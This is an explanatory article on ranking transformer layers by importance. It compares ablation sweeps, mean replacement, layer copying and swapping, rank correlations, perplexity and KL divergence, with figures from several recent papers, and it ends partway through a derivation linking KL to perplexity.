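# Measuring which transformer layers matter most: rankings from ablation, activation error and perplexity

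## What is a transformer layer, and what does ranking layers involve?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Removing some layers from a trained model makes it produce nonsense, while removing others hardly changes its predictions. To rank the layers, researchers give each one a score for how much it matters and sort them by that score. There are many ways to compute the score, and two reasonable methods can produce quite different rankings of the same layers.

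### The residual stream

Most of the models whose layers researchers rank are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The layers then update that vector one after another. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

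Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the usual picture of the middle part. Every token has one running vector, the residual stream, and all that a layer does to the stream is add to it. The hidden state at some depth is the value of the stream there. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then works on each token by itself. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the two steps as

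$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

For ranking whole layers it is handier to lump both additions together, as Kim and Lim (2026) do in *Functional Depth Is Learned*:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + g_l\big(h^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $g_l$ is the total update that the layer's two sublayers add. Papers usually number layers from zero, so layer 0 is the first. When the formula is applied through all $L$ layers, the final hidden state is the embedding plus $L$ updates.

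A few papers count each sublayer as a layer. Chen and Wei (2026) do this in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, so a network of 1,000 layers by their count has 500 by the more common one.

In most current models, each sublayer first rescales its input to a standard size, which is called pre-normalization. It computes $x + F(\text{LN}(x))$, where LN is the rescaling. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the stream itself bypasses this step and that one more normalization follows the final layer.

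### Why a layer can be skipped

To skip layer $l$, an experimenter sets $g_l$ to zero, and the formula becomes $h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)}$. The next layer then receives a sum with one term missing, which it can still process because the vector has the same length on both sides of the skipped layer.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used image classifiers to show how much the addition matters. They trained a residual network with 54 blocks and an older design, VGG, with 15 layers and no skip connections. Then they deleted one block or layer at a time, without retraining. VGG's performance fell to chance whichever layer they removed. The residual network's performance barely changed, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image. Their explanation is that a signal can pass through each block or go around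 it, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ routes from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of these routes, whereas deleting any VGG layer cuts the only route.

That result is about images, and language models are less forgiving in places, but the mechanics carry over. What does not follow is that skipping a layer costs the model only that layer's own update. Later layers now work on a different input, so their updates change too. Kim and Lim make this exact for two layers, $i$ and then $j$. With both present, the output is $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))$. Without layer $i$ it is $h + g_j(h)$. The difference is

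$$g_i(h) + \big[\,g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)\,\big].$$

If the two layers worked independently, the bracket would be zero. Pythia-6.9B is an open research model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. In this model, the bracket for neighbouring layers was typically 0.54 times as long as layer $j$'s actual update at the last checkpoint measured, up from 0.30 before training. So a good part of what a layer contributes may lie in its effect on the layers above it, which a measurement taken only at the layer itself will miss.

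Some recent models do not use the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models in which each layer's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs, with learned weights. The weights sum to one, so removing one layer's output also raises the share of all the others. *mHC* (2025) presents a design that replaces the single stream with several parallel ones and mixes them at every step. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version with four streams. To skip a layer in such a model, an experimenter must decide whether to keep the mixing. Most work on layer ranking concerns the plain residual stream, where this question does not come up.

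### Three meanings of importance

People who call a layer important may have any of three things in mind.

The most direct measure of a layer's importance is how much worse the model performs without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component of a trained model, without retraining, and observing what changes. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) ablated layers of OLMo, an open language model, and recorded its accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layer 16 alone cut accuracy by 66% on average, and on one set of science questions accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

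Importance can also mean how much the layer changes what passes through it. Measuring this requires no ablation, only a comparison of the hidden states before and after the layer. The best-known such score, Block Influence, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the two states. OLMo's layer 16 looks unimportant on a score of this type. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a snowball effect, in which the layer makes a small change that later layers amplify. This fits the bracket in the formula above, where a small $g_i$ can still have a large effect on $g_j$.

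People who compress models tend to care instead about how much error in a layer the output tolerates. Quantization, for example, stores weights with fewer bits, so every weight ends up slightly off. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) heavily compressed the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, one at a time. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, started at 23. It rose to between 26 and 29 when they compressed any one of layers 6 to 10, and to about 1.5 million when they compressed layer 0. They acknowledge that the last figure is so large partly because of a crude rule for choosing which weights to drop, and they emphasize the pattern across layers instead.

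The effect of ablating a layer doesn't always show how well the layer tolerates error. Ablation removes the layer's update, while compression replaces it with an inaccurate one. A tiny error, such as one from gentle rounding, may do little harm even in a layer the model cannot do without, while a large error could do more harm than removing the layer.

Discussions of layer importance often include a fourth kind of result, about how useful the hidden states at different layers are. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states from the middle of a model often make better text embeddings than those from the last layer. But each hidden state depends on all the layers below it, so its quality as an embedding is little evidence of what any one layer contributes.

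### The common recipe

Nearly all rankings come from the same procedure. The researcher first chooses an intervention, such as skipping or quantizing a layer, or a local statistic that needs no intervention. The researcher then chooses a readout, which is the quantity to record, such as accuracy, perplexity, the distance between hidden states, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Finally, the researcher runs the model on a chosen calibration text, scores every layer, and sorts the layers by score.

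Hinostroza and colleagues divide the resulting scores into local ones, which are computed only from a layer's input and output, and global ones, which are computed from the whole model's output after the layer is removed. Some global scores measure only whether the output stays the same, while others measure whether it is still correct, since an output can change without getting worse. One run over the calibration text gives a local score for every layer, whereas global scores for a 32-layer model take 32 runs, each skipping one layer, plus one run of the intact model.

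Changing any ingredient of a ranking, such as the intervention, can change the order of the layers. Garcia compared two ways of testing whether a pair of layers is interchangeable. One copies one layer's weights over the other's, and the other swaps the two layers' positions. Each test yields a list of layers that look safe to remove. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, removals guided by the swapping test did several times less damage than those guided by the copying test. On Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, the two tests did equally well.

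The readout can affect the ranking just as much. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) zeroed the activations of one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-3B, then measured how well the model still separated different uses of the same word. In the hidden states of later layers, zeroing a middle layer had the largest effect, reducing the separation by about 14%, compared with 8% for early layers and 4% for late ones. In the logits, the same interventions had the largest effect in early layers, where zeroing one layer removed up to 100% of the separation, compared with 35 to 38% for middle layers and around 5% for late ones.

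Researchers rank layers for different reasons. Some want to know how models use their depth. Kim and Lim point out that the number of layers is only potential depth, since a trained model might use its layers to make small, nearly independent corrections. Others want to prune, or delete layers to make the model smaller and faster, so they care about the bottom of the ranking. Basu and colleagues made LLaMA-2-7B run 1.22 times as fast by deleting whole layers, while zeroing individual weights brought no speedup on ordinary hardware. Still others want to decide how many bits to give each layer, keeping sensitive layers at high precision and storing the rest at lower precision, so the top of the ranking matters more to them.

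### Comparing two rankings

Researchers mostly use a rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings agree. It runs from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order). Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are two common versions. In an invented example, someone scores the layers of a five-layer model first by how much perplexity rises when each is removed, and then by how much each changes the hidden state. Rank 1 is the most important layer.

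| Layer | Perplexity rise | Rank by rise | Change to hidden state | Rank by change | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.12 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.09 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.41 | 1 | 2 |

Spearman's rho uses the differences between the ranks. With $n$ layers and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

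The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau instead compares the two rankings one pair of layers at a time. Five layers make ten pairs. The rankings agree on which layer is ahead in eight of them and disagree on two, layers 0 and 4 and layers 1 and 4. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Here that gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is often smaller than rho on the same data, as it is here, so a tau of 0.5 in one paper and a rho of 0.5 in another do not mean equal agreement.

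A rho of 0.7 is weak evidence that two rankings agree when they cover only five layers. Of the 120 possible orders of five layers, 14 would score 0.7 or higher against any given ranking, so chance alone produces such a score about 12% of the time. Real models have more layers, so the same rho is stronger evidence. With 32 layers, the rho between unrelated rankings varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The true spread is probably wider, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores and so don't count as 32 separate pieces of evidence. The first and last layers can also inflate rho, because two measures that both rank them at the top can show a fair correlation while disagreeing about everything in between. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers when they compared measures, on the grounds that these are obviously important and behave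 as outliers.

Since pruning uses only one end of a ranking, it often makes more sense to compare short lists: take the top (or bottom) $K$ layers from each ranking and count how many appear in both. Some overlap will occur by luck. If the rankings are unrelated, each of the $K$ layers on one list has a chance of $K/L$ of being on the other, where $L$ is the number of layers, so the expected overlap is

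$$K \times \frac{K}{L} = \frac{K^2}{L}.$$

If two rankings of 32 layers are unrelated, their top 8 layers will have 2 in common on average. They will have 4 or more in common about 8% of the time, so an overlap of 4 is only weak evidence that the rankings agree. An overlap of 5 or more is stronger evidence, since it happens by chance only about 1% of the time.

In the five-layer example, two lists of two layers would share 0.8 layers on average by chance. Both bottom lists consist of layers 2 and 3, while the top lists share only layer 0, which is barely more than expected by chance. Someone pruning two layers would delete the same ones under either measure, but someone choosing two layers to keep at high precision would get different answers. The rho of 0.7 does not distinguish between these cases.

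## What happens when one layer is taken out?

To rank layers by ablation, researchers remove each layer in turn and record how much worse the model gets. This procedure, a removal sweep, has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on the calibration text and record its perplexity.
2. Replace one layer, $l$, by the identity, so that its output equals its input.
3. Run the altered model on the same text. The rise in perplexity is the layer's score.
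4. Restore layer $l$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other layer, then sort the layers by score.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes running the remaining layers as usual after the skip in step 2. Layers below $l$ behave as they do in the intact run, so an experimenter can save their hidden states from that run and start each altered run at layer $l+1$. For a 32-layer model, this halves the number of layer computations, from 992 to 496. Without step 4, the removals would accumulate, and each score would depend on which layers had been removed earlier.

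### A sweep of LLaMA-2-7B

Basu and colleagues ran such a sweep on LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta whose perplexity on their test text is 5.47. For 21 of the 31 layers they could test, removing the layer raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. Removing layer 12, which holds about 3% of the model's weights, raised it the least, by 0.22 points (4%) to 5.69. Removing layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic.

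The paper does not name the layer that could not be tested. If it was the last layer, the sweep leaves out one of the model's most important layers. Another experiment, described below, shows that removing the last layer of this same model considerably worsens its performance.

A low score means that the model performs nearly as well on this text without the layer. The layer may still contribute when it is present, since later layers may compensate for its absence. Low scores for 21 individual layers also don't mean that all 21 could be removed together.

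Removing a layer can do serious damage even when it is not at the very start or end of the model. Garcia removed single layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Perplexity rose by 2.5% without layer 17, 6.6% without layer 10 and 23% without layer 1, but by 74% without layer 6. In GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, removing layer 5, 13 or 15 raised perplexity by 5 to 7%. Garcia also tested GPT-2-Medium on six benchmarks, where it kept 96.6% of its accuracy without layer 5 but only 62.5% without layer 0.

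The method used to remove a layer can slightly change the measured perplexity. Basu and colleagues sometimes skipped layers with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a layer's output, and sometimes deleted them from the model. The two methods gave slightly different perplexities, and the researchers attribute this to how the cache that attention uses for earlier tokens was handled. Layers with nearly equal scores are therefore safer to compare within one run than across two.

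### Attention and feed-forward sublayers

A single score for a whole layer can hide a large difference between its two sublayers. For example, *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu et al., 2024) examined the two sublayers of LLaMA-2-7B's last layer separately, measuring perplexity on 100 samples from PG19, a collection of old books.

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 | |
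| Attention sublayer | 7.65 | 0.05 |
| Feed-forward sublayer | 12.35 | 4.75 |
| Both | 13.37 | 5.77 |

Nearly all the damage comes from losing the feed-forward sublayer. Men and colleagues suggest that this sublayer is effectively part of the output step that follows it. The results are consistent with that idea, but they show only which sublayer matters, not what it does.

The two separate rises total 4.80, almost a full point less than the rise from removing both sublayers together, so the sublayer scores do not simply add up to the layer's score. Removing the attention sublayer causes almost no rise while the feed-forward sublayer is in place, but a rise of about one point once the feed-forward sublayer is gone.

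*BlockPruner* (Zhong, Wan and colleagues, 2024) prunes sublayers instead of whole layers. It can remove a layer's attention or MLP sublayer and keep the other, so a 32-layer model has 64 candidates instead of 32. It masks each candidate in turn and measures the model's perplexity on 256 samples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers. It then removes the sublayer whose masking gives the lowest perplexity, scores the rest again, and repeats.

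The first sublayers that Zhong and colleagues removed from the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2 were all attention sublayers. They also tried removing sublayers of only one kind. Removing attention did less harm than removing feed-forward sublayers until about 17% of the model's parameters were gone, after which performance fell sharply. Attention holds about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B, so 17% is roughly half of its attention sublayers. It seems that only about half of them can be removed without much harm, a difference that scores for whole layers would obscure.

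Scoring sublayers separately gives a modest gain. With about a fifth of LLaMA-2-7B removed, the model averaged 60.2% on five benchmarks when BlockPruner pruned sublayers and 58.6% when it pruned whole layers. The intact model averaged 69.0%. Across six models, the gain ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The advantage may also depend on the metric. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) report that the earlier *Shortened LLaMA* project found better task accuracy but worse perplexity from removing sublayers than from removing whole layers in models with more than 5 billion parameters.

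### What to put in the layer's place

Removing a layer always means replacing it with something, even if only a zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that no model component has a natural "off" value. Skipping a layer zeroes only the update it adds to the residual stream. Zeroing the layer's whole output would be far more destructive, because it would also erase everything earlier layers have added to the stream.

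Zero may look neutral, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be. A layer's update can be split into an average part and a part that varies with the input:

$$g_l(h) = \mu_l + \delta_l(h).$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean replacement keeps $\mu_l$ and removes only $\delta_l$. A layer that adds the same vector to every token, whatever the text, carries no information about the text. Skipping it could still do great harm if later layers depend on that constant shift, but mean replacement would do no harm because it would leave the layer's output unchanged.

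Mean replacement also keeps activations closer to their usual values. Zeroing can push them far outside the normal range, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns, so some of the damage may come from the unusual activations rather than the loss of the layer's computation. However, the mean depends on the text used to compute it.

Two other replacements are common. Resampling inserts the component's output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) develops optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that does the least damage. Zero and the mean are both constants, so the optimal constant does no more damage than either on the text used to find it.

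The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. *Through the Looking Glass* tested small sets of components that a method had linked to particular predictions. When only those components were kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if everything else was replaced with zeros, but in 3% if it was replaced with resampled outputs. Zeros did better because they also removed components that had been pushing against the prediction. The choice mattered much less when only the linked components were replaced. A single-layer sweep is more like this second case, so the choice probably affects it less than the gap between 33% and 3% suggests.

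Other interventions change the layer's weights or its position instead of its output.

| Intervention | What happens at layer $l$ | What little damage would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping (zeroing the update) | It adds nothing | The model copes without the layer |
| Mean replacement | It adds its average update | The model can do without the part that varies with the input |
| Copying | It runs with another layer's weights | The other layer can stand in for it |
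| Swapping | It trades places with another layer | The order of the two layers matters little |
| Averaging neighbours | It runs with the mean of its two neighbours' weights | A blend of the neighbours can stand in for it |

Only skipping and mean replacement remove a layer's computation without substituting another. Copying and averaging substitute a different computation, which can do more harm than removal alone. Swapping keeps both layers, so it gives little direct evidence of whether the model needs them.

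### Skipping, repeating and reordering

Sun and colleagues first tried skipping each layer of LLaMA-2-7B, and then tried swapping each layer with the next one, without retraining the model. They measured how well it predicted the last word of a passage. The model was fairly robust to both changes, except in the first few and last few layers.

They then altered a whole run of middle layers at once, making the run longer and longer, and took the median score over five benchmarks. These were the results, from most to least harmful:

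- Replacing every layer in the run with a copy of the model's centre layer was the worst by far, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing.
- Skipping the run did less damage.
- Running the layers in parallel, which means giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs, was better than skipping them.
- Running them in reverse order was better still.
- Running them in a random order beat reversing them.
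- Running them in parallel and feeding the average back in, three times over, did the least damage.

The middle layers are therefore not copies of one another, even though the model can do without some of them. If they were, repeating one would be harmless, but running the centre layer in place of five middle layers did more harm than skipping all five, because its updates were unsuitable there. The appendix of *Transformer Layers as Painters* compares the hidden states in the two cases. With the five layers skipped, the hidden states kept much the same pattern of similarity as in the intact model. With the centre layer repeated, they drifted apart, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

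Reordering layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Reordering hurt performance on mathematical word problems most. Mistral-7B behaved much like LLaMA-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order.

The parallel result is harder to interpret, because averaging also shrinks the updates. If $M$ layers all receive $h$, and layer $i$ outputs $h + g_i(h)$, then the average output is

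$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i(h).$$

The stream thus receives only a fraction $1/M$ of the combined update. With many layers in parallel, this is close to skipping them all. Feeding the average back in adds more of the missing update, which may be why it helps. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $M$, as expected under this explanation. They had a different explanation in mind, that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, and their results fit both.

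### Copying and swapping compared

Garcia's *No Free Swap* turns copying and swapping into two distances between layers. Let $p$ be the intact model's probabilities for the next token. Let $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ be the probabilities after layer $j$'s weights overwrite layer $i$'s, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ those after the two layers trade places. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a set of prompts, the replacement distance is

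$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i\leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j\leftarrow i})\big),$$

and the interchange distance is

$$d_{\text{inter}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i\leftrightarrow j}).$$

The first formula takes a maximum because copying $j$ over $i$ may do more damage than copying $i$ over $j$. Swapping is the same in both directions, so its formula needs no maximum.

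On Qwen3-8B, the two distances differ widely. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers that were at most three positions apart. Eighteen pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10, Garcia's threshold for treating layers as similar, but none had a replacement distance below 0.10. Layers 25 and 26 had the smallest interchange distance, at 0.056, but their replacement distance was 0.334, about six times as large.

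On Llama-3.1-8B, interchange distance was again smaller than replacement distance for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. But replacement distance was also small, falling below 0.05 for 27 of the pairs.

Garcia then used each distance to choose layers for removal. The table gives the rise in perplexity on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, along with a control that removed random layers.

| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by swapping | Chosen by copying | Random |
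|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, copying did 2.6 to 4.7 times as much damage as swapping. Much of that gap arises because copying did badly. It was worse than the random control at both sizes where Garcia reports one. The swapping figures for three and five layers also come from a version that picked layers only from a cluster between 15 and 21. When Garcia spread the removals out, the damage from removing three layers was 15.3%, only slightly better than the random control's 17.2%.

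On Llama-3.1-8B, the layers selected by the two rankings had none in common, yet removing either set did about the same damage. For three layers, the ranking from swapping gave layers 24 to 26 and the ranking from copying gave 9 to 11, and neither did noticeably better than the random choice. For five layers, swapping gave 22 to 26 and copying gave 7 to 11.

Another of Garcia's results on Qwen3-8B seems to contradict the table. Garcia checked how well each distance tracked the damage from removing single layers, and copying did better, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for pairs of layers compared with 0.62 for swapping. The damage was measured on only ten text samples, so the difference may not be reliable. A measure can also order the whole stack fairly well but misrank the few layers whose removal does the least damage, and only those matter for pruning.

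Why should a swapping test predict the cost of removal at all? Garcia argues that if two layers can trade places harmlessly, then each layer's update must depend little on the other's. That does not quite follow. Write $g_i$ and $g_j$ for the updates that the two layers would make to the same input $h$. Changing the order changes the hidden state by

$$\big[g_j(h+g_i)-g_j(h)\big] - \big[g_i(h+g_j)-g_i(h)\big].$$

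This difference is small if both brackets are small, or if they are large but nearly equal. Kim and Lim found that in a trained Pythia model the first bracket was typically about half as long as layer $j$'s update, which suggests that the brackets are not always small. Even when they are, removing a layer also removes its own update, which may be important. Garcia acknowledges that the link between swapping and safe removal is supported by experiments but has not been proved.

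The gap between the two distances (replacement minus interchange) grows during training. Garcia measured it in two 24-layer Pythia models, from random initialization to the final checkpoint at step 143,000. For neighbouring layers, the average gap rose from 0.035 to 0.263 in the 410-million-parameter model and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The rise was not steady from checkpoint to checkpoint.

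The gap between copying and swapping grows roughly tenfold with training, and the two tests agree on GPT-2-Medium. Neither result would be expected if swapping looked gentler only because it keeps both layers running, while copying eliminates one. Garcia's interpretation is that layers become specialized, so a neighbour cannot replace them, while the exact order of neighbours stays fairly unimportant. This specialization is uneven across the stack. In the larger Pythia model, the median gap at the end of training was only 0.067, far below the average of 0.403, so a few highly specialized pairs account for most of the increase.

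### Averaging neighbours, and a layer that escaped the test

Averaging weights is riskier than copying or swapping layers. Layers 4 and 5 are the closest pair in GPT-2-Medium by replacement distance, and skipping layer 5 raises perplexity by only 5.1%. But when Garcia merged the two layers by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677%. Two layers can compute similar functions with differently arranged weights, so averaging those weights may not produce a working layer.

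Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, used averaging to rank all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. Each layer in turn received the mean of its neighbours' weights:

$$W_l \leftarrow \frac{W_{l-1}+W_{l+1}}{2}.$$

Replacing layer 11's weights with averaged weights raised perplexity by 63,419% from a baseline of 22.6, while the same change to layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. Making the change to the first or last layer (0 or 29) altered perplexity by exactly 0.0%, and Wietrzykowski classed both layers as redundant.

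The formula cannot apply to those two layers, because each has only one neighbour. An exact zero at both ends suggests that the code left them unchanged and compared the intact model with itself. In a second experiment that supports this, Wietrzykowski added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, in 13 of the 30 layers. Noise in layer 29, the last layer, raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289, more than in any other tested layer except layer 11. Yet layer 29 ties for second-least important in the averaging ranking.

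Wietrzykowski used the scores to propose how much training each layer should get, so the error affected the proposal. It gave the two end layers only 15 to 20% of the full budget, although the paper describes their behaviour as anomalous.

The two tests also give different results for other layers. Averaging raised perplexity by 115% at layer 24 but only 13% at layer 3. With noise, perplexity reached 26.8 at layer 24 and 27.3 at layer 3, so the two layers were about equally sensitive. Averaging replaces a layer's weights with others that may be quite different, while noise spreads errors around the original weights, so there is no reason to expect the two tests to rank layers in the same order.

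The small differences in the ranking deserve little trust, because Wietrzykowski measured perplexity on only ten sentences. He describes layers 14 and 17 as "anti-layers", meaning layers whose presence makes the model worse. But averaging at layer 14 raised perplexity by 5%, and averaging at layer 17 lowered it by only 0.6%. The noise test gives the idea more support, since perplexity fell to 19.4 with noise in layer 14 and to 18.5 with noise in layer 17. On ten sentences, however, a few luckier word predictions could produce much of that improvement, and Wietrzykowski says the finding needs checking on other models and datasets.

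## How do perplexity and output divergence score the damage?

After altering a model with one of the interventions described so far, the experimenter has to measure the damage. The two usual measures are perplexity, which compares the altered model's predictions with a real text, and KL divergence, which compares them with the intact model's predictions. The two tend to agree about layers whose removal severely damages the model, but they can disagree about layers that matter little, which are often the majority.

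### Perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{PPL} = e^{\ell},$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat.

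Suppose an intact model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is 1.151 nats and the perplexity is 3.16, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. Removing one layer changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.8, which raises the loss to 1.380 and the perplexity to 3.98.

A paper could report this damage as a loss increase of 0.229 nats, a perplexity increase of 0.81 or a perplexity ratio of 1.26. If $\Delta\ell$ is the loss increase and $\text{PPL}_0$ the intact model's perplexity, then

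$$\text{ratio} = e^{\Delta\ell}, \qquad \text{perplexity increase} = \text{PPL}_0\,(e^{\Delta\ell}-1).$$

Both expressions increase with $\Delta\ell$, and $\text{PPL}_0$ is the same for every layer. All three numbers therefore rank a model's layers identically on the same text and give the same Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

Perplexity and loss can rank layers differently when their increases are averaged over several texts. Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 5 on an easy text and 50 on a hard one. Removing layer A raises only the easy text's perplexity, to 5.5, and removing layer B raises only the hard text's, to 52. Layer B has the larger average perplexity increase (1.0 against 0.25), but layer A has the larger average loss increase (0.048 against 0.020).

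The choice between perplexity and loss also affects how uneven the layers look. When Basu and colleagues compressed GPT-2 Small, the increase in perplexity was several hundred thousand times as large for layer 0 as for layers 6 to 10. Loss rose by 11.1 nats for layer 0 and by 0.12 to 0.23 nats for layers 6 to 10, a factor of only about 50 to 90. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257. The model with the damaged layer 0 had a perplexity of about 1.5 million, much worse than uniform guessing, because it gave tiny probabilities to tokens that did occur.

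Perplexity also depends on how much context each token gets. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026), a paper on how many bits to give each layer, uses a sliding window that provides at least 512 tokens of context and scores no token twice. The *Perplexity* documentation for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, warns against comparing perplexities between models with different tokenizers, or between projects that compute them differently. This doesn't prevent ranking the layers of one model with one program, but a rise of 0.5 points may mean quite different amounts of damage in different papers.

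### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the whole list of next-token probabilities. If $p$ is the intact model's distribution at some position and $q$ the altered model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The experimenter feeds both models the same text, computes this at each position and takes the average. Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of three tokens.

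| Next token | Intact model, p | Altered model, q | log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.154 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Weighting the last column by $p$ gives 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats.

The last column also gives the rise in loss if that token comes next. If the text continues with B, the altered model predicted better and the loss falls by 0.405. If a text contains enough such tokens, its perplexity falls, as happened when Wietrzykowski replaced layer 17 of SmolLM2-135M with an average of its neighbours.

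KL cannot be negative, because it weights the gains and losses by the intact model's own probabilities. The proof takes one line. Since $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \;\le\; \sum_v p(v)\left(\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}-1\right) = \sum_v q(v) - \sum_v p(v) = 0.$$

KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The KL formula doesn't use the token that actually came next. The text only supplies contexts for the two models to read, so the model's own output would work as well as a book. For this reason, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls KL a distance metric and perplexity a capability metric. A distance metric is useful for checking whether a compressed model behaves like the original. It is less useful for judging whether a layer helps the model, because a layer whose removal improved the model would still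 get a positive score. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found this limit in quantized versions of two large models. KL mostly measured how much a version disagreed with the original, and was only weakly related to whether the disagreements were for better or worse.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For a given model and text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of KL. If damaging one layer produces four times the KL of damaging another, it therefore changes about twice as many top predictions. Figures from llama.cpp fit this fairly well. Between a 4-bit and a 2-bit version of LLaMA-3-8B, KL grows 14-fold, so the square root rule predicts a 3.8-fold increase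 in changed top tokens. The actual increase is 3.6-fold, from 8.1% to 28.9%.

The square-root curve relating KL to changed predictions was nearly the same for nine kinds of damage, although removing layers changed about 5% fewer tokens than the curve predicts. On a single model and text, a ranking of layers by KL should therefore be close to a ranking by changed predictions. But the curve's height varied fourfold across combinations of model and text, so layers in two different models can have equal KL scores and still change different numbers of predictions.

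### How the two measures are related

In the three-token example, KL was an average of possible rises in loss. Extending that to a whole text gives an exact link between KL and perplexity. Write $p_t$ and $q_t$ for the two models' distributions at position $t$. From the definition of perplexity,

$$\log \text{PPL}(q) - \log \text{PPL}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}.$$

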